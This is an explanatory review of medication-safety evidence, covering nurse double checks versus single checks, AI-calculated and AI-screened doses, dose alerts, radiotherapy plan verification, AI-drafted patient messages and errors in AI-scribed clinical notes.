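Laboratory work suggests that loafing depends on how the check is set up. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had volunteers search 320 grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E that appeared in one image in ten. People working alone found about 40% of the targets. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 71%, slightly more than the roughly 64% expected from two people searching independently, and neither partner slackened. In a second experiment, the second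 searcher saw marks supposedly made by the first. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the images, then stopped. Second searchers spent less time on each image than first searchers, but not significantly less than people working alone. In the last quarter, the pairs still found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for one person.

So a primed check can work, at least when people have nothing else to do. In Cymek's earlier experiments, where volunteers ran three tasks at once, the second checker checked much less after seeing a reliable partner's answers. A ward is much more like those experiments. Cymek also describes an experiment on checking documents, in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. If the same is true in hospitals, the second checker checks least carefully when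 the first is nearly always right.

Nurses in the trial had more than one chance to detect an error for every two doses, and people find things more easily when they turn up often. Cymek notes that airport and breast screeners tend to miss rare targets for this reason. Dangerous errors are rare on a ward, so real catch rates for them are probably lower than 66% and 78%, and the gain from a second nurse could be larger or smaller than 11 points. Checking independently also added about five minutes to each set of drugs, and nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers that they could not check this way on a busy ward.

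### The unit that stopped

*Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes a children's hospital in Grand Rapids, Michigan, where error rates had not changed appreciably after five years and at least four projects to make nurses do double checks properly. After another error in the intensive care unit in 2019, the hospital asked a human factors specialist, who studies how people work with tools and each other, to lead the investigation.

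The hospital's software locked the nurse's computer until a second nurse signed. Finding the second nurse took 7.5 minutes on average and as long as 32, and clicking through the screens took the two nurses another five to eight minutes. The team concluded that the rule was using up time nurses needed to check carefully, and that each nurse could reasonably rely on the pharmacy, the barcode scanner or the other nurse to catch errors instead. They decided to try single checks.

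In the first year, the reported error rate for the affected drugs fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. Konwinski and colleagues published a fuller analysis in 2024, covering 40 months, 4,417 children and 37,968 doses. In that analysis, the difference in reported errors was no longer statistically significant, and deaths and length of stay did not change significantly either. A check took 1.9 minutes with one nurse and 9.7 with two. By the end, 94% of nurses preferred single checks, up from 59%.

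The result is encouraging for routine doses, but it is weaker evidence than the number of children suggests. The unit counted errors that staff reported, and staff report only a fraction of errors. A second nurse might also notice and report an error, so removing that nurse could lower the count without making anyone safer. Nurses still fetched a colleague when they had a question, so the study compares compulsory double checks with voluntary ones. The trial run also left out chemotherapy, intravenous feeding and children in cardiac intensive care.

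Rare harm is the hardest to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 high-risk doses kills a patient with double checks, and two in 100,000 do with single checks. If half of the 37,968 doses came after the change, the expected number of such deaths in that period would be 0.38. The unit would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none, and would then report that the change had done no harm. One more death wouldn't stand out in overall mortality either, because if 2% of the children died of their illnesses, there would already be about 88 deaths.

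Smaller before-and-after studies can be even less informative. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria that switched to single checks and recorded four administration errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months a year earlier. With so few errors, that difference could be due to chance, and so could a rise from five to ten.

### Whether to require any double checks

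Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when they need a colleague to check. Westbrook argues that double checks, as nurses do them in practice, show no benefit and take time away from watching patients, talking to families and giving urgent drugs promptly. Hospitals have also gained barcode scanning and electronic records since the practice began. Westbrook estimates that second checks cost Australian hospitals about A$5 million a day, a figure scaled up from one children's hospital.

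ISMP also wants only a few double checks, done independently and with attention to whether the drug makes sense for the patient. Both sides would therefore abolish most of the checks that the Sydney observers watched. They disagree about whether a hospital should still list some doses that always require a second check, even when the nurse is certain that everything is right.

Voluntary checking has a weakness that none of the studies above resolves. Nurses ask for help when something seems wrong, so a nurse who has misread an order and feels sure of it has no reason to ask. Mandatory checks are meant to catch these confident mistakes with dangerous drugs. Even nurses who have doubts don't always ask, and Pablo Garcia's nurse gave the tablets despite hers. The gain among experienced nurses in the 2026 trial gives some support to a short list of mandatory independent checks, provided that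 the hospital sets aside the time and a place to do them.

A rule that lets any two nurses check a drug could pair two recent graduates, and there was no sign in the same trial that adding a second recent graduate helps. Strengthening their single checks may be a better use of resources, since they caught 73% of errors when they knew nobody would check after them.

Double checks survive partly because they reassure nurses. Halligan and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses said a colleague's check eased the burden of responsibility. They also suspect that many double-check rules began as responses to local accidents and that nobody later tested whether they worked. A hospital that drops the check will need another way to support nurses who are worried about a dose.

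### Trials of single checking

A five-year English programme began in January 2025 and is due to end in a trial that introduces single checking to groups of staff at different times, according to Halligan (2025). A smaller study will run first on six wards or services in three hospital trusts. For this study, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, plan to remove the second signature from the electronic system and make a single check the default. New and temporary nurses can use a "supported" single check, preparing the drug alone but asking a colleague about one specific thing, such as a difficult calculation. This keeps the feature that may have made voluntary checks useful in Sydney. Observers will watch between 180 and 540 doses before the change and as many after it. The study excludes cancer wards, and the Michigan trial run similarly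 left out chemotherapy, which ISMP names as a candidate for a double check.

The later trial is meant to show non-inferiority, meaning that single checks are not worse than double checks by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers still have to choose that margin, which will apply to errors of all kinds. If one dose in ten contains an error, ruling out a rise of two percentage points takes roughly 3,500 doses in each group, before allowing for similarities between doses on the same ward. Ruling out a doubling of an error that affects one dose in 10,000 would take about 157,000 doses in each group. A trial of realistic size can therefore settle whether single checks let more common errors through, but the effect on the rarest and worst errors will remain a matter of judgement.

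Australia is moving faster. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* announces an A$5 million grant for Westbrook to lead the replacement of double checks with strengthened single checks in ten hospitals. The change could free more than 500,000 nursing hours a year, and the announcement already describes it as safe for children. The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that, for most doses on most wards, nobody has been able to show that the second nurse was making children safer.

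## Doses calculated or proposed by AI

Language models can now turn prescriptions into directions for patients, calculate doses, and screen doctors' orders for mistakes, all tasks in which medication errors can begin. They are appealing partly because there are too few people to do the screening. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports more than 1.2 billion prescriptions a year in the UK, where the health service lacks the capacity to meet its targets for medication reviews.

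Part of working out a dose is arithmetic, which a short program can easily repeat. The rest depends on facts about the patient and on clinical judgement.

### What AI gets wrong about doses

MEDIC, described in a 2024 study, turns doctors' prescriptions into directions for Amazon Pharmacy's customers. General language models were poorly suited to this. Bayati, one of MEDIC's developers, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that training barely penalises them for small errors such as changing a weekly dose to a daily one, which can kill patients taking methotrexate. The developers therefore used a language model only to extract details such as dose and frequency, and used fixed pharmacy rules to assemble the directions. According to Stanford University (2025), directions from other language models had 50% to 400% more errors. In Amazon's own system, MEDIC cut near misses by about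 33%. Near misses are mistakes that pharmacists catch before the patient gets the directions, so this figure doesn't measure the errors they missed.

Working out a dose from scratch is harder. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six free chatbots on antibiotic doses for three invented patients with failing kidneys. Six investigators entered the same questions between July and September 2025. Agreement with the investigators' own reading of the literature averaged 63%, ranging from 28% for Google Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot trained on medical literature. Each investigator also put the questions to one chatbot three times, and in the worst case the highest daily dose was 11 times the lowest. Experts often give a range of doses for such patients, so some disagreement is expected, but not an elevenfold difference. Newer models have since replaced these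 versions, so the percentages are out of date.

One of Claude's answers shows that a calculation can look careful and still contain serious errors. For a 10 kg toddler on a machine that filters the blood continuously, Claude correctly worked out how much fluid the machine would clear, then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day without showing how it got that dose. This was an underdose, since the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg a day for a child of that size. Claude also converted its dose to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, when the correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7. A nurse who set a pump from the hourly figure would give a large overdose of more than 3,000 mg a day.

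Shown calculations and statements of uncertainty were not much help in finding the errors. ChatGPT used equations for how the body handles the drug in 15 of its 18 answers, and the investigators judged the equations appropriate every time, but its agreement with the investigators was only 50%. All 18 of Claude's answers acknowledged uncertainty, so a doctor could not use those statements to decide which answers to check.

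In other studies, the AI looks for errors in doses that someone else has ordered. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, had six hospital pharmacists in Singapore review 40 invented patient cases containing 91 prescribing errors. An expert panel judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm and another 48 moderate harm. Pharmacists working alone identified and proposed an acceptable remedy for 46% of the errors. When a review by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was attached to the case, they did so for 61%. For errors that could cause serious harm, the rate with the AI was 66%, about one and a half times the pharmacists' rate alone.

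Those gains are uncertain, because overall results did not differ significantly between the pharmacists, the AI and the two together. It is also worrying that pharmacists correctly dealt with 52% of dosing errors alone but only 43% with the AI's help. Dosing was the only category in which they did worse with help. Ong and colleagues point out that Claude's training was not restricted to current dosing guidelines, and that doses vary between regions. They also compare the result with a study in which wrong AI predictions misled radiologists. With so few pharmacists, chance could explain a drop of nine percentage points. But the pharmacists saw the AI's review together with the case, so their check was primed, and a wrong or missing comment about a dose could easily have misled them. It would be safer for the pharmacist to settle on a dose before opening the AI's review.

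Automatic checks can also add errors. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested software that reads prescriptions on a phone. One step was meant to make the numbers match the prescription by searching for them in text up to 50 characters away, which on some sheets included the next drug. The step changed atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, from once to twice a day because it took the frequency from the line for metformin, a diabetes drug. It also cut a five-day course of the allergy drug cetirizine to three days, using the line for an antibiotic. Across three versions of the software, this step introduced seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs. Omissions were much more common than wrong doses. Even the version with a larger model found only 37% of the drugs and none of the 45 handwritten ones.

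### Morphine for a 12 kg child

Suppose a 12 kg child needs morphine at 0.1 mg per kilogram. The correct dose is 1.2 mg, but the AI writes 12 mg. The order names a real drug in a sensible unit, and the amount would be correct at the same rate for a 120 kg adult. A reader who knows children's doses may question the dose, but it is less obviously wrong than an order for 38½ tablets.

A program can recalculate the dose by multiplying the 0.1 mg per kilogram in the prescriber's instruction by the recorded weight of 12 kg, which gives 1.2 mg. It will find a mismatch with the AI's dose every time, whereas only a third of the nurse pairs in the sepsis simulation noticed a wrong weight-based dose. The program must take its numbers from the original instruction and the record. If the AI had misread the instruction as 1 mg per kilogram, recalculating from the AI's own text would give 12 mg and confirm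 the error.

A dose-range limit works even if nobody has recorded the prescriber's intended rate. The software divides 12 mg by 12 kg and compares the result, 1 mg per kilogram, with the hospital's maximum. A maximum such as 0.2 mg per kilogram would easily catch the error, but a 15 mg limit set with adults in mind and applied to everyone would miss it.

A pharmacist would probably notice a tenfold overdose and could also ask whether the child is already drowsy or has had another opioid. But a pharmacist could still miss it. The pharmacists in Singapore missed nearly half of the dosing errors when they worked alone, though their patients were much more complicated than this child.

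If someone enters a 12 kg child's weight in pounds, as 26.4 kg, the AI's arithmetic can be right and the dose still wrong. The AI would write 2.64 mg instead of 1.2 mg. Recalculating the dose would give the same result, and the range check would show the intended 0.1 mg per kilogram. A pharmacist or a second AI model working from the same screen would also see a dose that fits the recorded weight.

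| Check | 12 mg ordered, weight correct | 2.64 mg ordered, weight recorded as 26.4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Read-through | Catches it if the reader knows children's doses | Probably misses it |
| Recalculation from the instruction and recorded weight | Catches it | Misses it |
| Limit in mg per kilogram | Catches it | Misses it |
| Pharmacist reading the record | Probably catches it | Catches it only if the weight looks wrong |
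| Fresh weighing | Misses it | Catches it |

These checks fail together because they all use the same wrong number. The child's age could reveal the error, since 12 kg is a typical weight for a two-year-old and 26.4 kg for an eight-year-old. Software can compare the recorded weight with the child's age and previous weights, and prompt staff to weigh the child again if it doesn't fit, but it can't determine the correct weight itself.

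### Hard stops and dismissible alerts

When an order exceeds a limit, the software can warn the prescriber or block the order. The prescriber can dismiss a warning and continue, sometimes after choosing a reason from a menu. A hard stop, like the one for daily methotrexate, blocks the order until someone changes it or meets a set condition.

Hard stops are harder to ignore, but a badly set one can keep a patient from getting a drug they need. Someone who has taken opioids for months may need a dose that would be dangerous for anyone else. Hospitals therefore have to set hard stops well above the usual dose, and some overdoses fall below them. If the software warns above 0.2 mg of morphine per kilogram and blocks above 0.5, it will block the 12 mg order for the child but only warn about a threefold overdose of 3.6 mg, or 0.3 mg per kilogram.

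Dose limits also work only when staff use them. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. Staff programmed 96.1% of them with the pump's dose-limit software switched on and the other 542,051 without it. In the least compliant dataset, staff used the software for only 73% of infusions.

Prescribers override most alerts about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. It also describes a large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four significant alerts per admission. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

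An override can also be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and justified clinical choices among the reasons for overriding an alert. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, prescribers overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down these drugs slowly. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had a record of taking such a drug before, but only 4% when the patient did not. They were apparently reading the alerts and weighing them against the patient's history, although having taken a drug before does not prove that it is safe.

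Turning alerts off altogether would also be a mistake. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites research linking decision-support systems to reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors.

AI could make warnings more relevant by reading the whole record instead of matching two drug names. The cluster-randomised trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* tested AI advice that included red alerts for information the model classed as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's outputs and rated 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, a much higher rate of use than interaction alerts usually get.

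However, the trial found no evidence that the system changed prescribing. The odds of correct antibiotic use were 14% lower with the AI, with a confidence interval from 52% lower to 55% higher, so the trial could have missed a considerable benefit or harm. The experts also considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Good advice may not improve prescribing, even when clinicians partly follow it.

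False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem in everyday use than in tests. Suppose ten of 1,000 orders contain a dangerous error, and an AI catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It would produce about 59 warnings, of which nine (15%) would be real. Prescribers would learn to expect false alarms. For at least half of the warnings to be real, the AI could wrongly flag no more than nine of the 990 correct orders.

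Hospitals should therefore avoid simply adding AI warnings to their existing alerts. An AI could instead help suppress irrelevant alerts, or send its warnings to a pharmacist, as Ong and colleagues propose. Hospitals would then reserve interruptions and hard stops for the few orders that are nearly always wrong.

### How radiotherapy checks a dose

Radiotherapy departments have checked computer-calculated doses by a different method for decades. Planning software works out the shape and strength of each radiation beam so that the tumour gets the prescribed dose and nearby organs get as little as possible. Nobody can check the result by mental arithmetic. In *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification*, Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues call independent dose verification a mainstay of quality assurance.

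In an independent recalculation, a separate program recalculates the dose from the finished plan, using its own model of the treatment machine. Departments can also measure the dose by delivering the plan to a detector before treating the patient. According to *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*, the drawbacks of measurement include uncertainty in setting up the equipment and the time required on the treatment machine.

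*Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement* (Kry and colleagues, 2019) compared dose recalculation with hospitals' own measurements, using a dummy head and neck that hospitals irradiate as an external test. The 339 test results showed which plans had delivered an unacceptable dose. Recalculation was 12 times as sensitive to these failures as the hospitals' measurements. In an earlier count, with 18 failures, the measurements flagged one and recalculation flagged 13, so the ratio is based on a small number of bad plans. Recalculation raised more false alarms, and neither method was good at detecting modest errors. The result still shows that a physical measurement isn't automatically a better check than a calculation. The recalculation used the testing organisation's own reference models of the machines, so it did not depend on the hospital's model.

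Other mistakes come from outside the calculation, such as a plan for the wrong site. In *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*, Ford and colleagues (2012) examined 4,407 incident reports from two radiotherapy clinics, focusing on the 292 with the most potential for harm and 30 that were less serious. For each of these incidents, they asked which of 15 common checks could have detected it. A physicist's review of the plan before treatment could have detected 63%, and no other check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more brought no improvement.

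These percentages measure what a check could catch if the reviewer noticed every error within its scope. They are easy to mistake for actual catch rates. For instance, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, cite the 97% as errors detected before they affected the patient. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, measured what reviewers actually caught. Of 125 potentially serious errors that went through a physicist's review and were detectable there, the physicists caught 47, or 38%.

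The difference affects how many errors seven checks would catch. In Ford and colleagues' data, the average high-severity incident was detectable by four checks. If each had a 38% chance of catching it and their misses were unrelated, about 15% of such errors would get past all four. More would get through if the checks shared blind spots.

In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018), eight physicists reviewed mock charts containing planted errors and detected the errors in 67% of opportunities. They caught a mismatch between the planned and prescribed dose 92% of the time, but none caught a plan built on the wrong CT scan. Only about six reviews included the wrong-scan error, so its true detection rate could be as high as 39%. The difference makes sense because a reviewer can compare two doses on the page, whereas everything in a plan based on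 the wrong scan may agree with everything else. Recalculating the dose on the same scan would not reveal the error, just as recalculating a dose from a wrongly recorded weight would not reveal the wrong weight.

### AI-drawn outlines and AI-made plans

Before planning radiotherapy beams, clinicians need an outline of the tumour and the organs to protect on the scan. AI now does much of this outlining. NICE's *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* allows nine products in the English health service while researchers gather more evidence, provided a health professional reviews the outlines.

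The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) says the clinician doing that review should check each structure on every slice of the scan and in three planes, starting with the tumour and the organs close to it, where an error would change the dose most. Departments should set aside time for this. The guidance warns that AI outlines tend to be smooth and plausibly shaped, which makes some errors hard to see, and that AI makes different mistakes from people. It also recommends retesting the software regularly on a local library of scans, because its performance can drift while reviewers get used to its faults.

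Correcting an AI outline is careful work, but the doctor starts from the AI's answer, so the check is not independent. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) compared outlines that two experienced oncologists drew by hand for 15 patients with AI outlines that they later corrected for the same patients. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap, agreement between the two doctors' outlines of the prostate rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with AI. But for the prostate and rectum, the corrected AI outlines were generally no closer to an expert panel's version than the hand-drawn ones. Two doctors who start from the same draft will tend to agree with each other, whether or not the draft is right. The differences between the outlines did no obvious harm here, since new treatment plans made from each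 set showed no clinically significant differences in dose.

AI can also produce the treatment plan itself. Nealon and colleagues gave eight physicists automatically generated plans, half of which contained a deliberate error. The physicists caught 68% of the errors with their usual review and 88% two weeks later with a checklist written for that software. Their detection rate for doses scaled too high or too low rose from 25% to 75%. Practice may explain part of the gain, because everyone used the checklist second. The physicists found the 90-item checklist too long, and the researchers cut it to 18 items for a follow-up with trainees. They assigned each trainee to one of the two methods. Trainees caught 53% of the errors with the usual review and 70% with the checklist, a difference that could be due to chance.

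Software can do much of the physicist's review without a person. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* notes that two sets of professional guidance list 135 and 44 items for a physicist to check, many of which involve comparing the same values in two computer systems. *Automated contouring, treatment planning, and quality assurance for total marrow lymphoid irradiation* describes a program that marks such items as pass or fail, including the prescription, dose and beam energy. Gopan and colleagues estimated in 2016 that software could have caught 29% of the errors at their institution and 64% of those in an international database. Automating these comparisons would leave physicists more time for the errors that need interpretation.

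*Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital in Groningen checks AI-made proton therapy plans. A planner spends about two hours trying to improve each AI plan. A separate statistical tool predicts how little radiation each organ should be able to receive, so the planner can compare the plan with that prediction. A doctor, a planner and a physicist then go through the plan slice by slice. For every fifth patient, a planner also makes a complete plan by hand, and the hospital compares the two plans blind.

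Over 28 months, the team accepted all 78 adjusted plans. The planners' adjustments raised the share of patients whose plans met the coverage goal for areas at risk of hidden disease from 78% to 88.5%, but lowered predicted side effects by less than half a percentage point. The team may have accepted every plan because the plans were good or because the reviewers had stopped finding fault. The manual plans help to distinguish these explanations. For the 16 patients who had both an AI plan and a manual plan, all 16 manual plans and 14 of the AI plans met every clinical goal, but the AI plans gave less radiation to the salivary glands and spinal cord.

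The manual plans serve as an independent check on a sample of the AI plans. Making a plan by hand takes one to two days, so doing it for every patient would remove most of the benefit of using AI. Sixteen comparisons can show that AI plans are generally as good as manual ones, but they are too few to rule out rare failures. A fault affecting one plan in 50 would be absent from all 16 about 72% of the time. The statistical tool bases its prediction on how far each organ's outline overlaps the tumour area, so a wrong outline could mislead both the tool and the AI planner.

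### Which parts of a dose software can verify

Software can check a dose against numbers already recorded in a reliable source, but it can't check whether those numbers accurately describe the patient or whether the treatment is appropriate.

| Claim | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mg per kilogram for 12 kg is 1.2 mg | Arithmetic |
| 320 mg a day for a 10 kg child is 1.3 mg per kilogram per hour | Unit conversion |
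| The order matches the prescriber's instruction | Comparison, if both are in separate data fields |
| The dose is within the hospital's limit | Comparison, though people had to choose the limit |
| The child weighs 12 kg | A scale; software can only flag an unlikely weight |
| The outline surrounds the right organ | A trained person looking at the scan |
| This child should have morphine, at this dose | Clinical judgement about pain, breathing and other drugs |

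Ordinary software should do the exact checks on every AI-proposed dose before a clinician sees it. This requires the AI to put the drug, dose, unit, weight and frequency in separate fields. The checking program also needs to be tested with planted errors, because a program that reads the wrong line can change a correct dose, as the phone software did.

Clinicians could then spend their time on the weight, the diagnosis and the choice of treatment. For the most dangerous drugs, they would check these independently against the patient or the original source. In the toddler's case, a unit check would have caught the tenfold conversion error but missed that the total of 320 to 400 mg a day, though internally consistent, was less than half the dose the child probably needed.

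## AI-drafted patient messages and visit notes

Software can check a dose by recalculating it, but it can't check most sentences in a reply to a patient or a visit note this way. The usual safeguard is for a clinician to read the AI's draft before sending or signing it. A small experiment has measured how many errors clinicians catch when they read draft messages. For notes, researchers have counted the errors in drafts and the words clinicians change, but these counts don't measure how many of the errors clinicians catch.

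### Four errors in 18 drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 invented patient messages. The physicians could edit each draft or send it unchanged. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. The errors differ greatly in how much harm they could cause.

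| Error in the draft | Possible harm if sent |
|---|---|
| Misspelt drug name | Usually none; at worst, the patient takes a different drug with a similar name |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | A missed or mistimed dose, which matters most for frail patients |
| Failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot | The patient stays at home, and a clot that reaches the lungs can kill |
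| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis mistaken for a stomach bug | Without insulin and hospital treatment, acid builds up in the blood and the child can die |

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error. Fifteen missed the error in the ketoacidosis case, where the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses that would have been reasonable for most children with an upset stomach.

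Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as proof that somebody checked the message. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

The experiment was small, and physicians may read less carefully when no real patient is waiting. All 20 worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing their own replies. But nearly a quarter of the drafts were faulty, and if serious errors are rarer in a real inbox, physicians may catch an even smaller share of them. Airport and breast screeners miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare.

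In 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, judged 58% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients acceptable without editing and 7% unsafe if left unedited. Models have improved since, so the 7% is mainly a rough guide to how common such errors were then.

It still helps illustrate how much time review takes. If 7% of drafts are unsafe, physicians catch a third of those, and reading a draft takes 30 seconds, each unsafe draft caught takes about 21 minutes of reading. If a better model makes only 0.7% of drafts unsafe and the catch rate stays the same, each catch takes more than three and a half hours. Stopping the ketoacidosis message would be worth that time, but few people could stay alert for so long between errors.

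### What editing costs

In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warned that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. The warning comes from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), which used 146,000 patient messages paired with replies written by primary care clinicians. About 144,000 of these pairs served as training data. No clinician in the study edited an AI draft, so its figures for editing effort are estimates.

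The estimates come from a language model that compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and counted how much the clinician would have to delete and add. For the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20% of the draft matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 43% of what the clinician had written. Combining these measures into a single score, the researchers estimated that starting from the draft would reduce editing by about 26%. When they used another clinician's reply as the draft, the reduction was 24%. Much of the estimated editing therefore reflects ordinary differences in what clinicians choose to say, and a draft can need heavy editing without containing any error.

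The study's comparison of content is more useful for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Models without special prompts or training asked about them in only 2% and 5% of drafts. These models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Some of the clinicians were paid to write ideal replies and had a list of recommended elements, so replies written on a busy day may contain fewer questions, but the difference is still large.

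In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux had constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the drug might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Someone proofreading the diet advice might miss the mistake, which was to give advice before asking her for more information. The ketoacidosis draft had the same fault. Training models on examples of better replies raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%, so developers can at least reduce the problem.

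AI drafts save clinicians little time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing might offset this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In trials with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them, although many felt less burdened. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth study, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but he doubts that drafts help much if the physician edits 30% or more of the content.

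Looking up a dose in a patient's chart can easily take more than 20 seconds. A clinic that required a chart check for every draft would lose the time it hoped to save, so it has to decide which sentences justify a check.

### How speech becomes a note

An AI scribe records the consultation and transcribes it using speech recognition. A language model then selects what seems relevant, arranges it under headings and writes the note, which the clinician edits and signs. *For the record*, a review of this software in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which only has to be faithful to what people said, from writing the note, which requires judgement about what to leave out.

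Some errors occur before the software is involved. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes and the other repeated 12. In ten of the 20, the interpreter had misreported the patient's words, and the scribes repeated eight and ten of these, respectively. Checking the notes against the interpreter's English would not catch these errors, because the English was already wrong.

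Other errors arise when the software mishears a word or writes the note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from three commercial scribes. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an allergy tablet. A patient's inaudible name became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. One clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. After some telephone consultations, two of the products presented the patient's own descriptions as physical examination findings.

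The model can also record a patient's history as an instruction. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports a cardiology note that contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after the patient had only described having had cancer.

### How often notes are wrong

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from 25 mock consultations, using 18 different set-ups. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something invented. The notes also wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts.

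The doctors graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. They graded 44% of the inventions as major, but only 17% of the omissions. Because there were many more omissions, 286 of them were major, compared with 84 inventions. A reviewer who looked only for inventions would be looking for less than a quarter of the major errors.

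These rates are averages over experiments with an old model, and the researchers were developing their own product. The set-up greatly affected the number of errors. With one set of instructions, GPT-4 made four major inventions in 25 notes. When the researchers had it extract a list of facts before writing, it made 25 major inventions. The best set-up produced two major inventions and no major omissions. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a scribe's error rate will stay the same when the vendor changes its instructions but keeps the same model.

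In August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three newer scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, then two models tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented many of the invented names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors reduces the figure to 24.8%.

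Two clinicians checked separate samples of the surviving errors and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. But they also upheld all 13 of the rejected errors that the researchers had mixed in, so either the AI reviewers were too strict or clinicians tend to agree when asked whether a suspected error is real. When one of the models reviewed part of the material again, by the standard of an ordinary reviewer before sign-off, the share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. A vendor's error rate therefore means very little unless the vendor also explains what it counted as an error.

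At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe during real visits in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports their ratings of 356 of the scribe's draft notes from their own visits. The physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%. They also found that 9.3% included something from the conversation that didn't belong in the note or that the scribe had attributed to the wrong person.

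Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician considered a serious risk if left uncorrected. These errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, a false statement that the patient had diabetes, and a wrong dose in the treatment plan. The physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rate may have been higher.

Neither study compared the AI notes with notes that doctors wrote unaided. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own comparison, which found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. If those figures are roughly right, notes would contain many such errors even without AI.

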